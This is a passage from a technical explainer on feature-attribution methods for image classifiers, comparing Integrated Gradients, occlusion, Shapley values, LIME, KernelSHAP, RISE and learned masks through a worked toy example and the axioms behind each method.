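The gradient of the toy score is (0.5, 1), so it ranks the second feature higher. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, 0.5) and ranks the first feature higher. The gradient's ranking is right for choosing which feature to change slightly to raise the score, because adding 0.1 to x2 raises the score by 0.1, while adding 0.1 to x1 raises it by only 0.05. The Integrated Gradients ranking is right for explaining how the score rose from 0 to 2 as both features grew from zero, and it attributes 1.5 of that rise to the first feature.

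Integrated Gradients attributions also don't give the effect of removing a feature. Setting x1 to zero lowers the toy score by 2, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 3, which is more than the whole toy score, because each drop includes the whole product term. Integrated Gradients splits that term between the two features, so its attributions match neither drop.

Integrated gradients does not describe the prediction function's local shape. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, along the line from a black image to a photograph. The output for the correct class rose steeply near the black image and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from very dark copies of the photograph. A map for a brightly lit goldfinch therefore depends heavily on how the network responds to a barely visible one. Using these dark copies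 lets the method avoid saturation, where the output is nearly flat around the photograph, but it is also a reason not to use the map to predict the effect of a small edit.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found that they couldn't tell a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network by experiment, so they argued from axioms, properties that they thought any good method should have:

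- Sensitivity: if the image and baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature that never affects the output.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
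- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity wherever a feature has saturated, as x1 does in min(x1, 1) when it is above 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass the output back through the network layer by layer, violate implementation invariance. Both methods replace slopes with finite differences, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function and showed that each method gives the two networks different scores.

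Implementation invariance is suitable for describing the prediction function, but it is less obviously desirable for someone who wants to know which internal steps a network used.

### What singles out the straight line

Completeness holds for any reasonably smooth path between the baseline and the image, not just a straight line, because the total depends only on the endpoints. Suppose x1 rises from 0 to 2 before x2 starts to move. The term min(x1, 1) adds 1 to the toy score while x1 rises, and the product term adds 1 while x2 moves, so the attributions are (1, 1). If x2 moves first, they are (2, 0).

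Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line from the baseline to the image with two claims: that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry. Later work showed that both claims need extra conditions.

The claim about path methods came from a theorem in economics about sharing the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A classifier's score can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back on themselves. Such a path satisfies all four axioms, but it can give a feature a negative attribution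 even when the function only rises, which no average of one-way paths can do.

Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the image. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom limits the possible attribution methods to those that use one-way paths or averages over them. The family is still large, and includes the Shapley value, which averages over every order in which features can be switched on.

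Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a gap in the claim that only the straight path preserves symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have matching values, so a method can use a straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others without violating it. They admit that their counterexample is artificial and still recommend the straight path as the simplest option.

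Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with affine scale invariance, the requirement that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged. If the image and the baseline differ in every feature, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the image into all ones. The path must therefore have the same shape for every such image. Since all the features now have equal values, symmetry requires them to move together, along a straight line. So among one-way paths, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

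They also prove that several other sets of axioms lead to the same method. One set starts with products of powers of the features, measured from the baseline, and divides the credit for each product in proportion to the exponents. For x1^100·x2, the first feature gets 100/101 of the credit and the second gets 1/101. With a continuity condition, this rule determines the attribution for every function that a Taylor series describes. It also makes the toy result easy to see. The product term contributes 1, which is split evenly, and the first feature gets all the credit for min(x1, 1).

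These theorems are sound, but how persuasive they are depends on how much one wants the axioms to hold. Independence from units is important for a table that mixes temperatures and prices. The case for it is weaker for images, because pixels all have the same units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose. None of the axioms specifies which baseline to use.

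### How the baseline decides the map

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking while the model and the image stay the same. These are the Integrated Gradients scores for the toy function at (2, 1):

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attributions in each row satisfy completeness, and each row compares the image with a different baseline. A feature that has its baseline value always scores zero, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero.

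With a black baseline, every black pixel receives zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. They also describe a medical model in which zero stands for a missing blood sugar reading and serves as the baseline. A patient whose blood sugar really was zero would be dying, but the reading would receive no attribution for the model's warning.

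Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because a baseline should convey the absence of any object and have a predicted probability close to zero, so that the attribution scores divide up practically the whole prediction. A low probability isn't enough by itself. An attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map that used this photograph as its baseline could pick up traces of the alteration. They also accepted random noise as an image without objects, but found that black could give cleaner edges.

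Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines, each of which defines absence differently. The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel value to the end of the brightness range farther from it. No pixel then matches its baseline, but the result looks like a harsh negative of the photograph, with the object still visible. A blurred copy of the image defines absence as the loss of fine detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours, such as those in a clear sky, therefore receive little attribution, even if the classifier uses the sky.

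Random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but some of its pixels match the photograph by chance. If every brightness value is equally likely, about 4% of a noise image's values fall within five steps of the corresponding value in the photograph, and those get scores near zero even if they matter to the classifier. Averaging the scores over many noise images removes this effect.

A variant called expected gradients averages over a distribution of baselines, typically photographs from the training set. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, so the map explains how the output for this image differs from that for a typical one. This comparison is appealing, but it takes more computation because the estimate has to converge over the baselines as well as along each line. The images along each line are also blends of two photographs, a kind of image the classifier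 wasn't trained on. *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, a 2023 paper, criticises expected gradients for often scoring irrelevant background too highly.

Another option is to centre Gaussian noise on the photograph itself, which keeps the baselines close to it but changes what the scores measure. If the function is smooth and the noise has a small standard deviation σ, increases and decreases cancel on average, so the slope drops out and feature i scores about −½σ²·∂²f/∂x_i². The map then shows the function's curvature. For the toy score with σ = 1, the averaged scores are about (0.08, 0), so the map would be nearly blank even though the output is 2. Measuring contributions to the output requires a baseline with a different output, which may be far from the image.

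Sturmfels and colleagues also tested the baselines by deleting the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and recording how far Inception V4's output fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers deleted pixels by blurring them. Deleting a pixel requires choosing what to replace it with, so the test favors baselines that represent missing pixels the same way. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

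### Other routes to the image

Some methods keep a fixed baseline but change the path. On the straight line, all pixels brighten together, and the sum includes every steep slope along the way, even those at background pixels. Guided Integrated Gradients uses the gradients at each step to set the path, and brings in the least important features first. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov and colleagues show that this path produces less speckle outside a flower pot than the straight line does.

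The method assumes that this speckle is noise accumulated along the path, and a cleaner background is mainly evidence of plausibility. Sarpong and Commey also note that the adaptive path gives up symmetry, and linearity no longer holds in general, because the sum of two models may follow a different path from either one.

Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it, whereas a straight-line path from a blurred baseline fades the sharp photograph in over the blurry one. Every image on the blur path is a photograph at some level of blur, so it may be more like the images the classifier was trained on. But the attributions now depend partly on the order in which detail appears, and the developer chose to have coarse shapes appear before fine texture.

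### Completeness and local weights

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the prediction function has the form w·x + b. It seems reasonable that two images in the same region should get the same map, since the network applies the same weights to both. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls this property weak dependence, meaning that the map may depend on w and b but not on where in the region the image lies. The gradient has this property.

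They prove that a map can't in general have both weak dependence and completeness. Their definition of completeness is broader than the usual one, requiring only that some fixed formula recover the output from the map and the image. With D features, a linear piece has D weights and one constant, so D + 1 numbers describe it, but a map has only D. If the map varies continuously with those D + 1 numbers, two different pieces must share a map. These pieces give different outputs somewhere in the region, and no formula can recover both outputs from the same map and the same image. A similar argument covers differences from a baseline. The conflict disappears for networks without biases, and when the image and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

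Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function equal to x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The local weights are (3, 1) at all three points, yet the attributions favour x2 at the first, tie at the second and favour x1 at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. The attributions are misleading as a description of local sensitivity, but they accurately reflect the weights along the straight line from the baseline. For example, two thirds of the line to (1.5, 1.5) lies where x2 has the larger weight.

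Srinivas and Fleuret propose a full-gradient representation, which satisfies both properties by giving a score to every feature and every bias in the network. For min(x1, 1), written as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1), all of the credit at x1 = 2 goes to the constant 1 outside the max and none to the feature. These scores are exact but hard to draw, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into one value per pixel to make a heatmap. They acknowledge that the combined map again can't have both properties.

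### Do the axioms ask for too much?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness, dummy and linearity leave too little freedom. If a function depends on only one feature, completeness and dummy already settle everything: that feature gets f(x) − f(x′), and the rest get zero. Adding linearity, they show that for any smooth function the attribution equals

∇f(x)·(x − x′), taken feature by feature, plus a remainder.

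The remainder is zero if the function is linear. Otherwise, for methods that respond smoothly to changes in the model, its size is at most proportional to the number of features times M, the function's maximum curvature anywhere in the input space. They conclude that methods satisfying the axioms are all variations on gradient times input and may share its faults. They also think small repairs don't help much. For example, requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction.

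The theorem is less damaging than that conclusion suggests when the function bends a lot. An image has many features, and M covers all possible images, so the bound on the remainder may be very large. Even for the toy score, which has two features, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, 0.5) while gradient times input gives (1, 1). The axioms assign min(x1, 1) entirely to the first feature but do not determine how to split the product term, so any scores of the form (1 + s, 1 − s) satisfy them. Non-decreasing positivity keeps s between 0 and 1, and the straight-line path sets it to one half. The three axioms tightly constrain scores only for features that act alone, and nearly all features in a photograph act together.

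Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, choose an attribution for those, and build other functions by adding boxes together. One option is to score a feature by holding it at its value in the image and averaging the output over all values of the other features. If x1 ranges from 0 to 2 and x2 from 0 to 1, the scores in the toy example become (1.5, 1.25). They add up to 2.75, so they don't satisfy completeness. The method needs no baseline, but for a photograph it would average over every possible setting of the other pixels, and almost all of those images look like static.

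## What can be learned by hiding parts of the image?

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses part of a photograph is to cover that part and run the classifier again. This needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for commercial systems whose weights are secret. It also measures the effect of large changes, which the gradient predicts badly. But each altered image requires another run of the classifier, and the covered pixels have to be replaced with something.

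### Occlusion

The grey square that Zeiler and Fergus slid across photographs is the original version, now known as occlusion:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph and record the class score.
2. Cover a square patch with grey, run the classifier again and record how far the score drops.
3. Write the drop into the map at the patch's position.
4. Move the patch a few pixels and repeat until it has covered the whole image.

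In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature inside the network responded to the lettering on a car, but hiding the wheel changed the output most. Looking only at the internal features would have wrongly suggested that the lettering mattered most to the output.

The number of model calls depends on the patch size and the step. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-by-64 patch and a step of 8 pixels. On a 224-by-224 image, that gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 calls. A 29-by-29 patch with a step of 3 pixels takes 4,356 calls.

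The toy score f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x1·x2 equals 2 at the input (2, 1). If hiding a feature means setting it to zero, hiding x1 lowers the score by 2 and hiding x2 lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 3, more than the score itself, because each includes the whole product term.

Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. If the score is max(x1, x2) and both features equal 1, hiding either one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns 0 to both. The same can happen with a photograph of two dogs, or with a single object larger than the patch. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, placed a tennis ball on a black background and tried several patch sizes. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because enough of the ball always stayed visible. When it was 19 pixels wide, the largest patches marked an area bigger than the ball.

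A developer usually doesn't know in advance how large the relevant evidence is, so no default patch size is safe. Bansal and colleagues varied the patch from 5 to 53 pixels on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and found that the maps changed more with patch size than SmoothGrad's maps did with the number of noisy copies.

### The Shapley value

Occlusion double-counts because it removes each feature only from the complete image. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 theory of how to share the proceeds of a joint project, averages the effect of removing each feature over every possible order of removal.

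The two features in the toy score can be removed in two orders. If x1 is removed first, the score drops by 2, and removing x2 afterwards changes nothing. If x2 is removed first, the score drops by 1, and removing x1 then lowers it by another 1. The average drops are (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for x1 and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for x2. The drops add up to 2 within each order, so the averages do too. The product term again accounts for the difference, because its whole value is assigned to whichever feature is removed first, so on average each feature gets half of it.

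For any number of features d, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S appear before i, if we start from nothing and add features one at a time.

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gave (1.5, 0.5), but the two methods can give different results. For x1^100·x2 at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives the first feature nearly all the credit, while the Shapley value gives it only half because hiding either feature makes the output zero. The Shapley value uses only images in which each feature is fully present or fully hidden, so it doesn't capture how the function curves in between.

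The exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d subsets of the d features. Twenty features need about a million model calls, and the 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels in an ordinary input image would need about 10^59. Most programs reduce the number of calls in two ways. They group pixels into a few dozen segments, which also makes each removal large enough to affect the output, and they sample instead of evaluating every subset. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging over randomly drawn feature orders gives an unbiased estimate, whose random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. With 64 segments, 100 orders take about 6,300 calls.

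Grouping pixels into segments loses detail, though, because every pixel in a segment gets the same score, even if the segment contains part of an ear and some sky.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It replaces the classifier, near one image, with a linear model:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
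2. Make N copies, greying out a random set of superpixels in each. Describe each copy by a list z, with z_i = 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit φ_0 + Σ φ_i·z_i to the outputs by weighted least squares, usually allowing only a few superpixels to have non-zero scores.

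The coefficients φ_i form the saliency map. N is typically 1,000 to 5,000. In 2016, explaining one prediction of an Inception network took about ten minutes.

The toy example has only four copies, with scores of 0 (both features hidden), 1 (only x1 visible), 0 (only x2 visible) and 2 (both visible). If all four count equally, the fit gives (1.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley value. If each hidden feature multiplies a copy's weight by 1/4, the fit gives (1.8, 0.8). As the weights concentrate further on copies close to the original, the fit approaches occlusion's (2, 1). A developer can therefore move between the Shapley value and occlusion's scores by changing σ. The fitted model can also be wrong about the unaltered image. With equal weights, it predicts a score of 1.75, but the true score is 2.

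Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. Hiding superpixels won't reveal why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", and no linear model will describe the function well if it bends sharply within the neighbourhood. But the fitting error on the sampled copies shows how badly the linear model does there, and developers could easily report that error with the heatmap.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested whether LIME helps people spot a bad classifier. The experimenters trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The maps were useful and correct about the classifier, but this was a fairly easy case because the experimenters had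 planted a single, large and easily recognised cue.

LIME's map depends heavily on the segmentation. *SAM* reports that the map often changes when a developer reruns LIME with a different random seed, but that the number of superpixels matters far more. When Bansal and colleagues scored the maps by restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, the scores varied 130 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed. That ratio probably understates how much the seed matters for a single photograph, because it compares averages over the whole dataset, where differences between seeds mostly cancel out.

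LIME's faithfulness also depends on the segmentation algorithm. In the controlled tests of *AttributionLab* (2023), LIME passed a faithfulness test at both thresholds when the segments came from SAM, a large segmentation network unrelated to the paper of the same name by Bansal and colleagues. With each of two older algorithms, LIME failed at one of the thresholds. The classifier was the same throughout, so these failures were due to where the segments' edges fell.

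### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values if we change the weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a copy with |z| of its M segments visible the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|)·|z|·(M − |z|)],

where C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| segments out of M. The weight is infinite when all the segments are visible or all are hidden. In practice this means that the linear model must match the classifier exactly on those two images, which guarantees completeness. For the toy score, that forces the two scores to add up to 2, and the best fit to the other two copies is (1.5, 0.5).

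When 2^M masks are too many to evaluate, KernelSHAP uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee found that it needs fewer model calls than estimating each Shapley value separately by sampling. With 20 segments, a copy with one segment visible gets the same weight as a copy with 19 visible, and almost 50,000 times the weight of any copy with ten. KernelSHAP therefore relies as heavily on nearly blank copies as on nearly complete ones, whereas LIME relies mostly on copies close to the photograph.

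The name SHAP covers a wider family of methods based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee justify using these values with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one score per visible feature, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, features that are already missing get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset. The theorem takes as given the output v(S) for each set S of visible features, so it doesn't determine what should replace the hidden pixels.

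### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted maps that don't depend on a segmentation. RISE, or randomized input sampling for explanation, works like this:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to cover the image, and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, which darkens the hidden areas to black, and run the classifier.
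4. After many masks, give each pixel the average output, weighted by how visible the pixel was each time.

The RISE experiments used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The coarse grid limits the number of basic patterns to 2^49 and avoids masks that switch single pixels on and off, since such fine patterns can themselves distort a classifier's output. In a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

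*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the RISE score is essentially the mean output when a pixel is visible. For the toy score, it is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for x1 and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for x2. A third feature that never affected the output would score 0.75, the average over all four masks, so a positive RISE score doesn't by itself show that a pixel matters. Subtracting the mean output when the feature is hidden fixes this, giving 1.5 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and zero for the irrelevant feature. Random masks also leave some noise, and Petsiuk and colleagues show maps in which RISE finds the important object but also marks patches of background.

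### Learned masks

Instead of trying masks at random, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. They minimise

λ·(area hidden) + (class score of the masked image)

by gradient descent, usually in 300 steps. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. Unlike the other methods here, this one needs the model's gradients as well as its outputs.

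With λ = 0.5 in the toy example, the objective is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 when only x1 is hidden, 1.5 when only x2 is hidden, and 1 when both are hidden, so the mask marks x1 alone. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse search, for the smallest region that keeps the score high. That search keeps both features, since the score falls to 1 without x2. The first mask shows which features are enough to destroy the prediction when hidden, so a reader who takes it to show which features are enough to sustain the prediction would wrongly conclude that x2 is unnecessary.

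Gradient descent can also miss the answer. With λ = 1.5, hiding x1 would lower the total from 2 to 1.5. But because min(x1, 1) has saturated, dimming x1 slightly reduces the score by less than it increases the area penalty, so a search that starts from the unaltered image stays there. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem by starting from a circular mask that removes 99% of the score.

Blurring a highlighted region tests whether it supports the predicted class. The mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce. For a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box around it raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

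The weight λ, which balances area against score, is hard to choose. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes it by fixing the area in advance, finding the best mask of that size, and then choosing the smallest size that reaches a target output. Other settings also affect the map. Bansal and colleagues found that for an ordinary ResNet-50, Fong and Vedaldi's maps became noisier and sparser as the blur got stronger, and changed greatly with the number of steps.

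### Is the classifier responding to the hole?

All these methods compare a photograph with an altered copy. Few training photographs contain grey squares, so a drop in the score may come from the square itself rather than from the loss of what it covers. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) notes that a grey square in the background of a handwritten digit can look like a 0 or part of an 8. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Optimised masks are especially prone to this problem, because the optimisation favours any change that lowers the score. One of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks was meant to hide a pole but instead added sharp shapes to the sky.

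*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how blacking out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet images changes the predictions of a ResNet-50. As more patches were hidden, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This happened even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image hidden, the new labels had little to do with the original ones. The network classified a masked photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of black squares resembles.

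When LIME was run with eight fill colours, the top-ranked patches for ResNet-50 agreed across colours barely more than random rankings would. This is strong evidence against the maps, because only an arbitrary setting changed.

In a further test, Jain and colleagues found that blacking out the patches LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions about as quickly as blacking out patches in a random order. This doesn't establish that LIME's rankings were random because, as they point out, the damage from the black areas may hide any difference between good and bad rankings.

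The network outputs "crossword puzzle" when half the patches are black, so a map that reflects this correctly describes the prediction function over that neighbourhood of masked images. But most people look at the map to learn what the network used in the intact photograph, and the map may not show this.

### What to put in the hole

An early remedy was to fill the patch with random pixel values. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), this lowers the risk of adding a new shape that the network could recognise. The filled patch still leaves a square of noise in the image.

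Fong and Vedaldi preferred blurring, which creates fewer sharp edges. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, simplified versions of their masks lowered GoogLeNet's score quickly whether they filled the hidden region with a constant colour, noise or blur, which suggests that the masks were well placed. But blurring removes only detail, as a blurred baseline does for Integrated Gradients. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from what remains of it and its surroundings, so the score may hardly change even if the region matters.

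Inpainting goes further and uses a second network to fill the hole with plausible content. The result looks much more like a photograph, but each mask requires an extra run of the inpainting network, and the map depends on that network as well as on the classifier. If the mask covers one of a dog's eyes, a good inpainter will probably paint another eye. The classifier's score then stays high, so the map shows the eye as unimportant.

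A single painted eye is also only one guess at what the hole contains. A more principled method averages the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly be there, given the visible pixels. Lundberg and Lee use this conditional average to define v(S) for SHAP. Computing it for photographs requires a good model of photographs, so they suggest two shortcuts. The first treats the features as independent, which means filling the hole without regard to its surroundings. The second, used if necessary, also treats the classifier as linear, which allows a single average fill. The independence assumption fits images poorly because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent on each other.

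Values that ignore the surroundings are called interventional, and Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP computes these by default. In general, the two definitions agree only if the features are independent. Researchers disagree about which is right, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model's output is x1, and in the data x2 always equals x1, with both equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. The interventional Shapley values are (0.5, 0), while the conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25) because x2 reveals x1, even though the model never uses x2.

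Interventional SHAP values seem better than conditional ones for showing what the prediction function does, but they depend on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in this example. This is harmless when the model is x1. When the model is ResNet-50 and the impossible input is a photograph full of black squares, the model may again predict "crossword puzzle" because of the squares. Conditional values avoid such inputs, but they mix facts about the classifier with facts about photographs. I know of no definition that avoids both problems, so a SHAP map needs a note saying which one was used.

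### Changing the classifier's side

Another approach is to train the classifier to handle missing pieces. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed at random, and its predictions then changed much less as patches disappeared. This requires a new training run, and the map explains the retrained network rather than the original one.

Vision transformers offer an option that needs less computation. Each patch they process is tagged with its position, so a developer can leave patches out without filling the gaps. With ViT-S, Jain and colleagues found that the predictions mostly survived the loss of large parts of the image, and when they changed, the new labels were still related to the old ones. Removing patches in the order LIME ranked them for this network also changed its predictions faster than using a random ranking or one made for ResNet-50. Because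 there is no fill colour to choose, the maps can't differ over that choice, but this consistency isn't evidence that they are right. The method works only for models that accept an incomplete set of patches, and only for regions made up of whole patches.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes MCal, which corrects a model's outputs by calibration. It works with any model that provides logits, but many commercial systems don't release them. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how missingness bias depends on the architecture and on how varied the dataset is.

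### Searching for better masks

Recent work has focused on finding informative masks with fewer model calls. A greedy search starts with everything hidden, reveals whichever region raises the score most, and repeats until the image is complete. This ranks the regions but does not measure how much each contributes. The first choices can also be poor when features affect the score only in combination. For example, if the score were 0.5·x1·x2, revealing either feature alone would not raise it.

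Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, address this with a method called TRACE. It samples masks that reveal a fixed number of regions, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and samples again with a preference for the regions those masks share. The greedy search then starts from the best mask found. They divided ImageNet photographs into 64 regions and measured insertion, the average score as regions return in ranked order, and deletion, the average score as regions disappear in that order. These are the results for correctly classified photographs:

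| Classifier | Search | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |

On CLIP RN101, a network trained to match images with captions, a related method called CoPAIR did better. It first tries pairs of larger regions, and it reached an insertion score of 0.704 with 3,390 calls. On the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868. A faster search called PhaseWin needed only 1,750 calls for ResNet-101 but scored 0.804. Starting PhaseWin from TRACE raised its score to 0.821 and reduced the calls to 1,520.

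The search does reduce the number of calls, but it is less clear that it improves accuracy. Insertion improved in both comparisons in the table, while deletion got worse. The search also maximises the score of a partly revealed image, which is almost exactly what insertion measures, so a high insertion score mainly confirms that the search worked. Gu and colleagues still fill the hidden regions from a baseline image, so the same doubt about the effect of the filled regions applies to their rankings.

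## Do these methods share one goal, and why do their maps differ?

The methods give quite different attributions for the toy score f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x1·x2 at the input (2, 1):

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1 | Slope at the input |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.66 | 1 | Average slope over noisy copies |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | Slope times the feature's value |
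| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | Share of the rise along a straight line |
| KernelSHAP | 1.5 | 0.5 | Average drop over both orders of removal |
| LIME, weight 1/4 per hidden feature | 1.8 | 0.8 | Linear fit to masked copies |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | Drop when only that feature is hidden |

All of these numbers are correct, and they differ because the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad rank the second feature higher, gradient times input gives a tie, and the other four methods rank the first feature higher. Someone who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that some of the methods were broken, or that the model, which is a one-line formula, was too complicated to explain.

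### Fitting a simple model to the classifier

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that eight popular methods have more in common than this suggests. Each one fits a simple model to the prediction function in some neighbourhood of the input, which they call local function approximation. The explanation is

g* = argmin_g E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)].

Here g is a linear model, ξ is random noise that turns the image x into an altered copy, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between g and f on that copy. The method picks the g with the smallest average loss, and the weights of g are the saliency map. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered copy.

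The eight methods use two kinds of loss. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g. Gradient matching compares their slopes, so it determines g only up to a constant. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise instead of hiding features.

| Method | Noise | Loss | Scores if f(x) = w·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Added, Gaussian, shrinking to zero | Gradient matching | w_i |
| SmoothGrad | Added, Gaussian | Gradient matching | w_i |
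| C-LIME | Added, Gaussian | Squared error | w_i |
| Gradient times input | Image multiplied by a factor just below 1 | Gradient matching | w_i·x_i |
| Integrated Gradients | Image multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | w_i·x_i |
| LIME | Features switched on or off, exponential weights | Squared error | w_i·x_i |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on or off, Shapley weights | Squared error | w_i·x_i |
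| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Squared error | w_i·x_i |

SmoothGrad minimizes the loss E‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖² over w. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = E[∇f(x + ε)], which is the SmoothGrad map. C-LIME fits the outputs of f instead of its gradients, but it gives the same weights with enough noisy copies of x.

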